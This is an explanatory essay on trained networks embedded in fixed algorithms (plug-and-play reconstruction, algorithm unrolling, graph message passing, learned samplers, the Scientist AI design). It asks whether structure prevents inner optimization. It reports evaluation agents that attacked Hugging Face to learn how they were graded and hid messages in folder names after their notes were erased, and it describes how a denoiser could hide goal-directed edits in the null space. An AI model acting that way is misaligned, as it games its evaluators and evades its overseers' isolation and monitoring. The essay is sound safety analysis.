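# Learned parts inside fixed algorithms, and whether the algorithm's structure rules out unintended or goal-directed computation

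## Three algorithms with a trained network inside

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes until the outputs fit a set of examples. Engineers can train a network to do a whole task, but in signal processing, chemistry and physics they often keep most steps of an algorithm that people already understand and use a trained network for the step that nobody knows how to write well by hand. The steps they keep are the *fixed structure*, and the network is the *learned part*. The learned part's *intended role* is the function its designer names for it, such as removing noise from a picture.

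Some AI safety researchers worry that training can produce networks that pursue goals nobody gave them. A network inside a well-understood algorithm seems like a good candidate for an exception, because the algorithm appears to determine what the network does. Whether it actually does depends on the details of each design.

### Reconstructing an image from measurements

A medical scanner records a list of numbers y, from which the image x has to be reconstructed. The physics of the machine determines how y depends on x. Often the dependence is linear, so that, apart from noise, y = Ax, where x lists the pixel values and A is a known matrix. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) mention magnetic resonance imaging, CT scans and seismic imaging as examples in *Comprehensive Examination of Unrolled Networks for Solving Linear Inverse Problems*.

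There are usually fewer measurements than pixels, so many images produce the same y. Suppose an image has two pixels and the scanner measures only their sum, which is 10. The images (5, 5) and (7, 3) fit equally well, because raising one pixel and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the measurement. Such changes form the *null space* of A. To choose among the images that fit, a method needs prior knowledge about what images look like. Classical methods supply it with a function g(x) that is small for plausible images and large for implausible ones. They then reconstruct the image by finding the x that minimises ½‖Ax − y‖² + g(x).

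One standard algorithm for this, proximal gradient descent, alternates two steps. The *gradient step* improves the fit to the measurements. It computes Ax_k, the measurements that the current guess x_k would have produced, and subtracts the real ones. Multiplying by Aᵀ, the transpose of A, translates the discrepancy back into pixels, and the guess then moves against it by a step size γ. In the two-pixel example, a start at (0, 0) with γ = ½ lands on (5, 5) at once. The *proximal step* brings in the prior. It takes the result v of the gradient step and returns the image x that minimises

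g(x) + (1/2γ)‖x − v‖²

This image is a compromise between being plausible and staying close to v. Someone who met that formula without its history might take it for a description of denoising: v is a corrupted picture, and the output is a nearby picture that looks right. Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, whom Tan, Mukherjee and Tang (2025), in *Solving Imaging Inverse Problems Using Plug-and-Play Denoisers*, credit with the pioneering work, drew the practical consequence. One can drop g altogether and put an existing denoiser D where the proximal step was. For proximal gradient descent this gives the *plug-and-play* iteration:

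x_{k+1} = D(x_k − γAᵀ(Ax_k − y))

Everything inside the outer brackets is fixed, and D is learned. Whether the iteration still converges now depends on D. Engineers typically train D on clean pictures with artificial noise added, without reference to any scanner, so the same D can be used with many different matrices A.

The learned part matters in such a system. Melnyk and Neumayer (2026), in their lecture notes *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems*, trained a denoiser with about four million weights on 360 photographs and used it in a closely related iteration to undo blur and a twofold loss of resolution. The reconstructions scored 27.2 decibels on a standard measure of closeness to the true image, compared with 25.8 for a hand-written prior that penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. The gain comes from whatever the weights encode about photographs.

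### Passing messages on a graph

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some of them. In a molecule, for example, the atoms are nodes and the bonds are edges. In many classical graph algorithms, each node exchanges information only with its neighbours, the nodes it shares an edge with. An algorithm can find the shortest routes from a starting point by having each node keep an estimate of its distance from that point, pass the estimate to its neighbours, and replace it whenever a route through a neighbour is shorter.

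Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, set out a general template for neural networks that compute in this manner, and showed that at least eight earlier models fit it. Each node v holds a state h_v, which is a list of numbers, and each edge carries a description e_vw. One round has three steps:

- message: every neighbour w of v contributes M(h_v, h_w, e_vw)
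- sum: m_v = Σ_w M(h_v, h_w, e_vw), over all neighbours w of v
- update: the new state of v is U(h_v, m_v)

After a set number of rounds, a readout function R turns the node states into an answer about the whole graph, such as a property of a molecule. Training determines the message function M, the update function U and the readout R, while the designer fixes which nodes exchange messages, that messages are summed, and how many rounds there are. *What Graph Neural Networks Cannot Learn* (Loukas, 2019) describes the same sequence, with the message and update steps as general functions that ordinary neural networks implement.

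So the algorithm fixes less here than in image reconstruction, and it defines the network's intended role less precisely. One can check a denoiser by comparing its output with the clean image. The term "message function" specifies little beyond where the network sits in the algorithm. Unless the designer wants the network to imitate a particular algorithm, such as one for finding shortest routes, there is no correct message to compare its output with, so it is hard to say what would count as a departure from its intended role.

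### Sampling with a learned proposal

Statisticians and physicists often need random draws from a distribution that they can evaluate but cannot sample from directly. They usually draw candidates from an easier distribution, the *proposal distribution*, and then correct for the difference between the two.

A sampler can correct for the difference between the proposal and target distributions in several ways. In rejection sampling, which *Distribution Matching Evolutionary Algorithms for Rare Event Sampling* (2026) presents as the simplest case, the sampler keeps each candidate with a probability that rises with the ratio of its target probability to its proposal probability. It therefore rejects more of the candidates that the proposal produces too often. The Metropolis–Hastings method builds a chain by comparing each candidate with the current sample. If it rejects the candidate, it counts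 the current sample again. Importance sampling keeps every candidate and weights it by the ratio of target to proposal probability when computing averages.

A trained network can supply the candidates. *NeuMC* (Białas, Korcyl and colleagues, 2025) describes software that does this for lattice field theory, where physicists sample the possible configurations of a field on a grid. Traditional proposals change a small part of the grid, often a single site, so successive samples resemble one another, and near a critical point the chain takes a very long time to produce a nearly independent sample. A network can propose an entire new configuration at once. Training brings its distribution close to the target, and the acceptance rule or importance weights correct the remaining error. This correction requires the probability of each candidate under the proposal, so *NeuMC* uses normalizing flows,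 a type of invertible network for which that probability is easy to compute. If the network keeps learning while the sampler runs, further conditions apply, including that changes to the proposal must shrink over time (*Neural Importance Resampling*, 2025).

The pattern also appears in an AI system proposed in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which is meant to make honest predictions and have no goals. Its Explainer, a learned proposal model, suggests statements relevant to a question, and its predictor then estimates how likely those statements are to be true. This only partly resembles a physicist's sampler, because the predictor is itself a trained network, whereas in lattice field theory a hand-written formula checks the proposals.

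### Unrolling an algorithm into layers

In a plug-and-play method someone trains the denoiser first and inserts it afterwards. One can also train the learned parts in place, inside the algorithm. This is *algorithm unrolling*, and it goes back to Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*. Their problem was to describe an input y as a combination of a few columns of a matrix A, which means finding an x with Ax close to y and most entries zero. A standard algorithm for this, ISTA, is the two-step loop from image reconstruction with a very simple proximal step: a shrinkage function h_θ that moves every entry towards zero by θ and sets the small ones to exactly zero. Multiplying out the gradient step turns each iteration into

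x_{k+1} = h_θ(Wy + Sx_k), where W = γAᵀ and S = I − γAᵀA

Each iteration consists of two matrix multiplications followed by a simple nonlinear function, much like one layer of a neural network. Gregor and LeCun wrote out a fixed number of iterations as that many layers. They learned W, S and θ through training instead of calculating them from A. For training, they used inputs paired with their best sparse codes, which a conventional solver had found beforehand.

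They named the result LISTA, for Learned ISTA. Monga, Li and Eldar (2019) report in their review *Algorithm Unrolling* that it reaches a given accuracy around 20 times faster than an accelerated version of ISTA. Gregor and LeCun's explanation is that the learned matrices only have to work for inputs like those in the training set, so training solves "a restricted problem of interest, not the general problem". They also warn that LISTA may fail to reach the optimal code if it runs for more steps than it was trained for. LISTA gains its speed by departing from ISTA. After training, S need not equal I − γAᵀA for any matrix A, although Monga and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that the best weights approach such a relation asymptotically.

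LISTA uses the same S in every layer, but later designs often give each layer its own weights. Graph networks also come in both forms: *Neural Message Passing with Edge Updates for Predicting Properties of Molecules* (2018) mentions models that use a single message function for all rounds. Designers use separate weights to improve performance. *Understanding Trainable Sparse Coding via Matrix Factorization* (2016) found shared weights less effective for sparse coding, and Chen and colleagues make the same case for imaging, where a separate network can replace the proximal step at each iteration.

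Giving each stage its own weights loosens the connection to the original algorithm. As Melnyk and Neumayer point out, such a network in effect applies a different denoiser each time, and one can no longer interpret the whole as minimising one fixed objective. Training can also split the task across the stages in ways that would be impossible with a single denoiser. The usual training loss does little to prevent this. According to Chen and colleagues, the most popular loss compares only the final output with the true image, so no term in it requires, for example, the third stage's output to be cleaner than its input. Other losses also score the intermediate images.

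### What a learned part might compute instead

*Unintended computation* is anything a learned part computes in addition to or instead of what was intended. The term covers very different things that are important to distinguish.

A learned part can perform its intended role well and still carry extra information. For example, one stage of an unrolled network could remove noise well but also leave a faint pattern in its output that marks where it detected an edge, and a later stage could use that pattern. Similarly, message vectors could encode how many neighbours the sender has, along with their other contents.

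A learned part can also compute a different function. A denoiser trained on portraits might detect that its input is a face and fill in a typical face, which would look like denoising as long as the test pictures were ordinary portraits. Correct final answers do not rule this out. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026), which concerns networks trained to execute textbook algorithms, observes that comparatively little work has examined whether the intermediate computation follows the algorithm.

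Finally, a learned part could search for outputs that bring about some outcome. Only this is *goal-directed computation*. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines a similar concept, an optimizer, as a system that internally searches a space of possibilities for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A trained network that does this is a mesa-optimizer, or *inner optimizer*. Because the definition concerns what happens inside the system, a bottle cap is not an optimizer. It keeps water in the bottle, but a human designer did the searching. Likewise, a network does not necessarily search just because training selected it for low error.

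An inner optimizer need not be goal-directed in the sense that matters here, though. In the image loop, proximal gradient descent searches for an image that scores well on an explicit objective, even when every step is written by hand, so it seems to meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer. But that objective compares the image only with the measurements and the prior, and doesn't include what a doctor does after looking at the image. A denoiser would be goal-directed if it darkened a spot *because* a radiologist would then order a second scan. Bengio and colleagues draw a similar distinction for predictions, where a system may forecast the effects of its own answers without choosing those answers to bring the effects about.

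In all three algorithms, the trained network is meant to do something other than steer events, so a goal-directed search inside it would be one kind of unintended computation. Ruling out all unintended computation would therefore rule out goals, but unintended computation can also occur without a goal. A denoiser with a hidden edge pattern, or one that paints typical faces, may be unreliable, but neither is evidence of a goal.

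### The argument in premises

The reasoning that would exempt these networks from worries about goals is short:

1. The algorithm only performs inference. It estimates an image, works out a property of a graph, or draws samples from a given distribution.
2. The network has the form of the algorithm.
3. So the network only performs inference.

The first premise is reasonable for the algorithms above when every step is hand-written. The second is close to how specialists talk. Monga and colleagues write that an unrolled network can be "naturally interpreted as a parameter optimized algorithm". They were contrasting its interpretability with that of ordinary networks, in which nobody can tell what the individual weights are for. Whether an unrolled network could have goals is a separate question.

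People who set out to build a system that only performs inference have been cautious about relying on its structure alone to prevent agentic behaviour. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier account of the research programme behind the honest predictor, describes a model of the world joined to a machine that uses it to answer questions. It calls this design non-agentic but still includes strategies against agentic behaviour that might emerge unexpectedly. The 2026 paper bases much of its case on how the predictor is trained.

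My main difficulty is with premise 2, because "has the form of" can mean two things.

 

In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) distinguish *generic* from *specific* algorithmic interpretations of a network. A generic interpretation describes the wiring, meaning which operations follow which and where the learned parts sit, so it fits every network with the same architecture, whatever its weights. A specific interpretation depends on the trained weights and identifies the algorithm whose steps the network carries out with those weights.

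If "the form" means the algorithm's wiring, premise 2 is true by construction, even before training. The conclusion would then have to hold for every setting of the weights, and it does not. Suppose the denoiser D ignores its input and always returns the same unrelated image. The iteration still has its gradient step, its step size and its slot for a denoiser, but nobody would call it inference, because its output has nothing to do with the patient in the scanner.

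If "the form" means the computation that the trained weights carry out, the conclusion follows. But premise 2 is then a claim about the result of training, and it has to be established for the particular network. Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary training doesn't ensure that premise 2 holds, because it can move the weights to values with no clear relation to the algorithm that inspired the architecture. They call this discrepancy the *algorithmic alignment gap*. The short argument is persuasive largely because readers accept premise 2 as a claim about the wiring, then draw a conclusion that requires it to be true of the trained weights.

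The size of the gap varies. Zhang and colleagues keep it small by starting from weights that implement a known algorithm exactly and limiting how far training can move them, so the trained network roughly keeps its original interpretation. Premise 2 is then approximately true of the weights as well as the wiring, and the remaining question is how much unintended or goal-directed computation a small departure from the original weights could contain.

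## The view that structure settles what the network does

Engineers who unroll algorithms have better reasons to trust structure than those in the short argument. A classical algorithm is readable because someone wrote each step for a reason. Monga and colleagues argue that when its iterations become layers, "the network layers naturally inherit interpretability from the iteration procedure". In a table comparing the approaches, they rate the interpretability of unrolled networks as "high", the same as that of hand-written algorithms, and that of general-purpose networks as "low".

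### Few free numbers and named results

The claim is most convincing where training sets very little. *Deep Unfolding* (Shlezinger, Segarra and colleagues, 2025) describes a radio base station that sends data over several frequency bands and must adjust its antennas quickly. The algorithm uses a formula for the achievable data rate. Each iteration moves one set of analogue settings, and one set of digital settings per band, in the direction that raises the rate. Fixed steps then bring the settings back within the hardware's limits. Training chooses only the step sizes, so with eight bands and five iterations it sets 5 × (1 + 8) = 45 numbers. A badly chosen step size can overshoot, but it can't make the algorithm optimise a different formula, so it is hard to see where a goal would fit.

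Other designs leave more to training. Shlezinger and colleagues distinguish four: learning the step sizes, learning quantities in the objective itself, adding a learned correction to each update, and replacing an inner computation with a small neural network. All four keep the sequence of iterations. In an iterative algorithm, each iteration often passes a better estimate of the answer to the next, and engineers can monitor these estimates.

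Some of these intermediate values have names. Monga and colleagues describe DUBLID, a network for photographs with an unknown blur. It treats the photograph as a sharp image smeared by a *blur kernel*, a small picture of how a single point of light spreads out. Each layer uses learned filters and thresholds to update its estimates of the kernel and of the sharp image's edges. Fixed steps then remove negative values from the kernel and rescale it to sum to one, so every layer produces something that could be a blur kernel, whatever filters the network learned. An engineer can display the kernel to check it. If the camera shook sideways, the kernel should be a short horizontal streak, and a ring would mean that something had gone wrong.

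The name given to part of a network is a better guide to what that part computes if training enforces it. In an ultrasound network from the same review, one output is meant to show tissue and the other blood, and the training loss compares each with its own reference. If DUBLID were trained only on the final image, the names of its intermediate kernels would not have the same support.

These networks are also small. DUBLID has about 23,000 weights, compared with 12 million in a conventional deblurring network that Monga and colleagues list beside it. They argue that an unrolled network needs less training data than a general-purpose one because it can represent fewer functions. This also leaves less room for unintended computation, although 23,000 weights are still far too many to interpret one at a time.

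Their confidence doesn't extend to every network with an algorithm around it. They discuss plug-and-play methods separately, as a related technique, and concede that the replaced steps are "still approximated abstractly via conventional neural networks". The boundary between these methods and unrolling is blurry, since their survey of unrolling includes a CT method that replaces its proximal steps with convolutional networks. But an argument about 45 step sizes gives little reason to think that structure settles what a denoiser with four million weights, like the one described earlier, does.

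### Deriving the weights as well as the layers

Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) make a more ambitious claim in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*. They promise a "fully rigorous mathematical interpretation" of deep networks, layer by layer, which they get by starting from an objective and working out which layers would optimise it.

Their objective uses the *coding rate* of a set of points, roughly the number of bits needed to record them to a given precision. Points that are more spread out need more bits. The network should make the coding rate of all the data high and the coding rate within each class low, so that each class is compact and the classes lie in different directions. Each layer takes one step uphill on the difference:

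z_{ℓ+1} ∝ z_ℓ + η(E z_ℓ − Σ_k γ_k π_k C_k z_ℓ)

Here z_ℓ is the position of a data point at layer ℓ, and η is the step size. The matrix E pushes all the points apart, while C_k pulls class k together. The number γ_k is the share of the data in class k, and π_k is the estimated probability that the point belongs to it. The sign ∝ means the layer rescales the result to length one.

In this network, ReduNet, a formula computes the matrices from the training points, one layer after another, without adjusting them to reduce errors. Buchanan and colleagues tested a 2,000-layer version on three clusters of 500 points each. The clusters shrank almost to single points at right angles to one another, and new points from the same sources ended up in the same places.

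ReduNet has no learned part of the kind that causes the difficulty, so premise 2 of the short argument holds for its weights as well as its wiring, apart from the approximation in estimating a new point's class. Ordinary training would bring back the algorithmic alignment gap. According to *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026), an unrolled model should descend on its objective "by construction", because its designer built it as a descent algorithm. After ordinary training, one has to measure whether the objective still falls from layer to layer.

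Buchanan and colleagues also argue that standard architectures, including the transformer, can be understood as unrolled optimisation. Transformers underlie today's language models, and some of those models do pursue outcomes. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, recount how roughly 700 AI agents in an OpenAI security evaluation took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the evaluation was graded. If having the form of an optimisation algorithm were enough to exclude goals, those agents would not have had any. Buchanan and colleagues don't claim that this form excludes goals. They study what each layer does to the representation of data.

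### Supplying the search by hand

AI safety researchers have a different reason to care about fixed structure. In 2019, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues suggested that hand-written optimisation might make a learned optimizer less likely. For example, the best chess and Go programs combined a trained network with a hand-written tree search, which tries out sequences of moves. They argued that a network that had to play equally well alone would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. If the programmer supplies the search, learning another one inside the network would improve play less.

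This reasoning is fairly reassuring for image reconstruction, because the gradient step already searches for an image that fits the measurements and the denoiser does not need to. But the argument only concerns what training would favour, so it leaves open what the denoiser could compute.

A reader of the online version asked how hand-writing the search would help, since the danger was supposed to come from an optimizer with the wrong objective, and in this proposal the objective is still learned. One of the authors replied that the proposal "might help prevent mesa-optimization from happening at all". They had not claimed that it would improve the learned objective.

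According to another reply in the same discussion, a further benefit is that if a network only supplies the objective, programmers know where the objective is and can train or constrain it directly. In a fully learned optimizer, they would have to find it among the weights. The reply includes the caveat that the objective could still be badly wrong in situations unlike the training data. Its argument also depends on the assumption that the parts have learned what they were supposed to learn and contain no additional optimizer, which is what is in dispute when someone tries to show that a learned part contains no optimizer.

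In a discussion of AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go using a learned network and a tree search, a commenter expected the network to play very well even without the search. One of the people who had proposed hand-written search put the network alone at about the level of an International Master, which is strong but not superhuman, and guessed that it was already doing some search internally. The guess shows that they did not assume a network used alongside hand-written search would do no search itself.

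### Scientist AI: a predictor inside hand-written code

The most developed attempt to use structure for safety is Scientist AI, the design behind the honest predictor mentioned earlier. The description of its parts has changed since *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* appeared in 2025. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, describe a generator of hypotheses and an estimator of probabilities. Bengio and colleagues call the corresponding parts the Explainer and the Predictor, and add two more:

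- The *scaffold* is hand-written code that calls the other parts. Any agency the system needs is supposed to be here, where people can audit it.
- The *guardrail* is the Predictor in a second role, estimating whether an action, or the release of an answer, would cause harm.

Lu and Bengio give the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. Suppose that the patch is for a hospital's server, and that the question is whether it will interrupt the booking service. With invented details, the query would go through the system like this:

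| Step | What happens | Fixed or learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The scaffold takes the assigned goal and proposes installing the patch | Fixed, unless it calls a trained model |
| 2 | The scaffold asks how likely an interruption is | Fixed |
| 3 | The Explainer suggests a relevant statement: "the booking service reads the file that the patch changes" | Learned |
| 4 | The Predictor estimates how likely the statement is, and how likely an interruption is if it is true or false | Learned |
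| 5 | The system averages the estimates | Fixed |
| 6 | The guardrail estimates the probability of harm with and without the patch | Learned |
| 7 | Code compares the two with a threshold, then allows the patch or withholds it | Fixed |

Suppose the Predictor gives the statement a probability of 30%, and gives an interruption a probability of 40% if the statement is true and 1% if it is false. The overall probability of an interruption is then 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.01, or 12.7%. If an interruption is the harm in question and its probability without the patch is 2%, the guardrail compares the two probabilities in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where they differ by about 1.96. This exceeds a threshold of 1, so with that threshold the system would withhold the patch and could ask a human or fall back on something safer.

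Most of the steps are fixed, but every probability comes from the Predictor. If it had given 2% instead of 40%, the average would have been 1.3%, and the same code, working correctly, would have let the patch through.

Fornasiere and colleagues write that the Explainer need not meet the same safety standard as the Predictor, because the Predictor judges whatever the Explainer produces. They compare the arrangement to proof systems in which a limited but trustworthy verifier checks a powerful but untrusted prover. The Explainer still has some influence. A Predictor with perfectly consistent probabilities would give the same answer whichever statements it considered, but the Explainer is useful because the Predictor's quick estimates can be inconsistent. An Explainer that never mentioned the shared file could therefore change the result.

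The comparison with proof checking is also limited because the Predictor is itself a trained network, so there must be another reason to trust it. Bengio and colleagues explicitly base that trust on how they represent the data and how they train on it. They would record most texts as somebody's statement, so that the Predictor treats a company's claim that its product is safe as evidence about the company and leaves open whether the product is safe. The training is also *consequence-invariant*, meaning that no training signal depends on the effects of deploying the model's outputs. With further assumptions, they prove a bound on the probability that such training produces a dangerous Predictor.

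The 2025 paper calls Scientist AI "safe by design", and that design includes a training objective isolated from the real world as well as the arrangement of parts. The 2026 argument is narrower still. It does not cover misuse or honest mistakes, and it does not show that the Predictor can't be built into an agent. For the step that converts texts into attributed statements, Bengio and colleagues give a list of requirements but no finished algorithm. Lu and Bengio surround the Predictor with independent checks, restricted permissions and monitoring outside the agent's control.

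### What the wiring guarantees

Some restrictions hold whatever the network's weights are. A denoiser that receives only an array of pixels cannot use the patient's name or the clinic's timetable unless they affect the pixels. This rules out many schemes that need such information. The restriction is much weaker for the Predictor, whose input can be a statement about almost anything. The structure can also restrict outputs. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of a scale, which can only display how heavy something is. The Predictor likewise returns only a probability, though the scaffold may act on it.

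The wiring can also prevent a network from carrying information from one call to the next. An ordinary feed-forward denoiser keeps no information between patients. This matters for inner optimizers because, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, a system that can store intermediate results has more time to carry out a complicated search. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* includes the absence of persistent recurrence, internal or external, among its measures against agency.

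External memory is easy to overlook. Within a single reconstruction, the image passes from one iteration to the next and can carry a faint pattern. The OpenAI agents in Lu and Bengio's account were supposed to work independently in separate test sessions, but they found they could leave notes for one another in a shared service for installing software packages. When OpenAI rebuilt the service and erased the notes, the agents wrote messages in folder names. Showing that a network has no memory between calls requires checking both its internal connections and everything it can write to and later read.

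The Explainer's statements are in ordinary language, so people can more easily examine the reasons behind a prediction. Fornasiere and colleagues expect this to make any goals "harder to hide, and easier to discover should they exist", which is a much weaker claim than that there would be none.

Because the parts are separate, engineers can also test each one on its own. They can check a denoiser against clean pictures and ask the Predictor questions whose answers they already know. But even a good denoiser test covers only the inputs the engineers chose. Inside the loop, the denoiser receives the output of the gradient step, which can contain errors that look quite different from the artificial noise in the test.

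## The view that a learned part can compute almost anything

The opposite view starts from the algorithmic alignment gap, the possibility that the trained weights carry out something other than the algorithm that shaped the network. One can describe LISTA as performing sparse coding whatever matrices W and S training produces, but one has to examine those matrices to find out what the network computes and whether the result is still a sparse code of the input. The sparse-coding description is generic in the sense of Zhang and colleagues, and so is the reading of transformer blocks as steps of an optimisation algorithm.

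In *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning*, Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues (2026) give a general answer to how much a learned part could compute. They start with a computation written as a circuit, a finite arrangement of elementary operations such as adding, multiplying and taking a maximum, then replace each operation with a small block of neurons and keep the wiring between them. The resulting network computes the same function to within a chosen error, and its size depends on the size of the circuit. For example, finding the shortest routes between all pairs of k places takes on the order of k³ operations, so a network of manageable size can do it. They also prove that a very broad class of feed-forward architectures can approximate every continuous function, as long as it includes one operation that is more than a linear map plus a constant.

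So a large enough network could find the shortest route across a map in its input, even if its designer calls it a denoiser. Size limits what the network can compute. The 45 step sizes in the radio example cannot encode a route finder, and a denoiser with four million weights has far more capacity than DUBLID, which has 23,000. The other limits come from the surrounding algorithm, which determines what the network receives and what happens to its output.

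### What a denoiser can return

In the plug-and-play iteration the denoiser never receives the measurements y directly, only the output of the gradient step. That turns out to be little protection. If the iteration starts from a black image, x_0 = 0, the denoiser's first input is

v_0 = 0 − γAᵀ(A·0 − y) = γAᵀy

When A has full row rank, meaning that no measurement is a combination of the others, this input determines y completely:

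y = (1/γ)(AAᵀ)⁻¹Av_0

The right-hand side is a matrix multiplication, which a single layer can perform, so the denoiser can recover y and return any function of y that a network of its size can compute. Its weights would have to encode A, though. Training an unrolled network for one scanner involves A, but training a denoiser on photographs does not.

The gradient step returns in every iteration, so one might expect it to undo whatever the denoiser added. The two-pixel scanner is a simple case where it does not. There A = [1 1] and y = 10, and the step size is γ = ½. Let the denoiser add up its two input pixels, call the sum s, and return

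D(v) = (s/2 + h(s), s/2 − h(s))

for some function h. The first gradient step gives (5, 5), so s = 10 and the denoiser returns (5 + h, 5 − h), where h is short for h(10). These pixels still sum to 10. The next gradient step finds no discrepancy and changes nothing, the denoiser again receives a sum of 10, and it returns the same image. The loop has converged after one iteration with a perfect fit to the measurement.

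This happens for every h. With h = 2 the result is (7, 3). With h = −40 it is (−35, 45), which no camera could record but which fits equally well. Since s equals y throughout, h can be any function of the data, such as 2 when y is even and 0 when y is odd. In a realistic scanner with a large network, h could be the output of a search that uses a model of a radiologist's behaviour to choose pixels that would bring about a second scan. That would be goal-directed computation, and the gradient step would leave it unchanged, as it would any other h.

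The images (h, −h) make up the null space of this scanner. Any image splits into a part that the measurements determine and a null-space part that they do not:

x = A†Ax + (I − A†A)x

Here A†, the pseudo-inverse of A, turns measurements into the smallest image that best fits them. For example, the image (7, 3) splits into (5, 5) and (2, −2). Shi, Chandler and colleagues (2026) point out in *NullFlow* that the second part does not affect the measurements, so prior knowledge has to supply all of it. They describe reconstruction as "generation of plausible null-space content".

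Real scanners leave much more than one number free. Shi and colleagues test magnetic resonance imaging at fourfold and eightfold acceleration. In the simplest setup, a scan at fourfold acceleration records a quarter of the usual measurements, which puts about three quarters of the image's dimensions in the null space. Their method confines the network's contribution to the null space, so every image it generates fits noiseless measurements exactly. They can draw a hundred different reconstructions from the same data. When they filled in a missing block of a photograph, a single reconstruction scored 24.4 decibels for closeness to the true image, and the average of a hundred scored 26.7. Averaging helped, so the individual reconstructions must have differed, although all of them fitted the measurements.

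The fixed step corrects changes outside the null space, but in this version of the loop the denoiser acts last and can undo the correction. If the denoiser returned (9, 9) whenever the pixels sum to 10, the gradient step would move the image to (5, 5) and the denoiser would change it back to (9, 9). The final image would then imply a measurement of 18, and anyone who compared that with the recorded 10 would notice the error. The same comparison would not reveal a change that lies in the null space.

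The need for images to look natural further restricts h. *GSNR* (2026) points out that natural-looking images occupy only a small, low-dimensional part of the null space, so most choices of h would look wrong. This restriction comes from the viewer and the training data, since the gradient step does not restrict h within the null space. It is weakest where it matters most, because a scan with a small lesion and one without it can both look natural. *Learned Regularization for Sparse-View CT* (2026) cites a definition of hallucinations in tomography as errors in components that the measurements "cannot stably determine". The word "stably" extends the problem beyond the null space to components that affect the measurements so slightly that noise hides their effect. The prior determines how these components appear in the picture too.

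### Computing with a denoising loop

The two-pixel denoiser does its whole computation in one call. A loop could also spread a long computation over many calls, using the image to store intermediate results. Liu (2025), in *Perfect diffusion is TC0*, studied how much computation is possible this way in diffusion models, which turn random noise into a sample by applying a denoising network many times. This loop has no measurements to fit. The network's intended output at each noise level is exactly defined as the *score*, the direction in which the logarithm of the probability density rises fastest.

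Liu proved two contrasting results. The first is that if the network exactly matches the score of some distribution, the number of denoising steps needed doesn't grow with the length of the input, and the whole loop can only solve problems in the class TC0. Circuits of a fixed depth can solve these problems for inputs of any length, using a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with that length. A single pass through a feed-forward network of fixed depth already falls in this class, so looping in this case doesn't make problems outside the class solvable.

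If the network does not have to match any score, the loop can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. Liu's construction treats the current sample as the position of a ball in a space with many dimensions. Some coordinates hold counters, one holds the current line of a program, and one gives the ball room to move between lines. The network's output pushes the ball along grooves, with one set of grooves for each instruction. For example, if the first counter is zero at line 32, the ball might follow a groove that adds one to the second counter and leads to line 23. Otherwise, it would roll on to line 33. A force towards the centre of the groove stops random noise from knocking the ball out. A machine with two counters can carry out every computation that a Turing machine can.

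This makes the dispute about structure more precise. The same loop is limited to a narrow class of computations if the network computes the score exactly, but can perform any computation if the network is free to compute something else. Trained networks fall between these cases because they approximate the score. Liu conjectures that the limit still holds if the approximation is good enough, but does not prove it. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that the limit holds as long as the error is small enough for a constant number of steps to suffice.

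Even the exact case gives limited reassurance that the learned part does not pursue goals. TC0 restricts how many steps of reasoning can depend on one another. Liu notes that a single pass of a bounded-depth transformer is also in this class. One pass through a large transformer can do a great deal, and a short search over a few outcomes might also fit in TC0.

### Message passing as a general computer

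Loukas supports this view for message passing by comparing graph networks with LOCAL, an older model from distributed computing. In LOCAL, a computer sits at every node of a graph. In each round it receives messages from its neighbours, computes any function of them, and sends out new ones. A node in a graph network receives only the sum of its neighbours' messages, but that sum can preserve every message if the nodes are distinguishable. For instance, each node can write its message into its own section of a long vector. Loukas proved that the two models are equivalent, layer by layer, if the message and update functions are powerful enough.

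From this it follows that a graph network can compute anything a Turing machine can compute about a connected graph, under four conditions:

- the message and update functions in every layer are Turing-complete, meaning that they can carry out any computation themselves
- there are at least as many layers as the graph's diameter, the number of edges between its two most distant nodes
- there is no limit on the width, the number of values that a node's state can hold
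- every node has a unique identity

A chain of six atoms illustrates the condition on layers. Information moves one bond per round, so after five rounds the atom at one end can hold a description of the whole molecule and run any program on it. One round is enough if the network has a sufficiently powerful readout function, as Gilmer and colleagues' template allows. Each node collects a description of its neighbourhood, and the readout assembles the graph from these descriptions and runs the program on it.

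No actual network meets all four conditions, and researchers disagree about how demanding the identity condition is. *How Hard Is It for Message-Passing GNNs to Simulate One Step* (2024) calls unique identifiers "a rather strong assumption". Without them, networks of this kind can't distinguish two separate triangles from one ring of six, because every node in both has two neighbours that look the same. But Soeteman, Benedikt and colleagues observe in *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* (2026) that node features act as unique identifiers in many practical settings. Loukas's experiments, in which networks had to detect rings of four nodes, suggest that a network may fail to learn something it is able to compute. The networks learned the task on small graphs when identities were consistent, but failed to generalise when identities changed from graph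 to graph.

Loukas also proved what the structure does forbid. His lower bounds concern networks without a readout function. They hold even if every layer can compute any function of its input, so no amount of training gets around them. They arise because a network with d layers of width w can move only so much information across the graph. In the worst case, for a graph with n nodes:

| Task | Requirement |
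|---|---|
| Detect a ring of a given odd length (five or more) | dw at least of order n/log n |
| Compute the diameter exactly | dw at least of order n/log n |
| Estimate the diameter to within a factor of 3/2 | dw at least of order √n/log n |
| Approximate a shortest path | d√w at least of order √n/log n |
| Find the largest set of nodes with no edges between them | d at least of order n²/log² n, for constant width |

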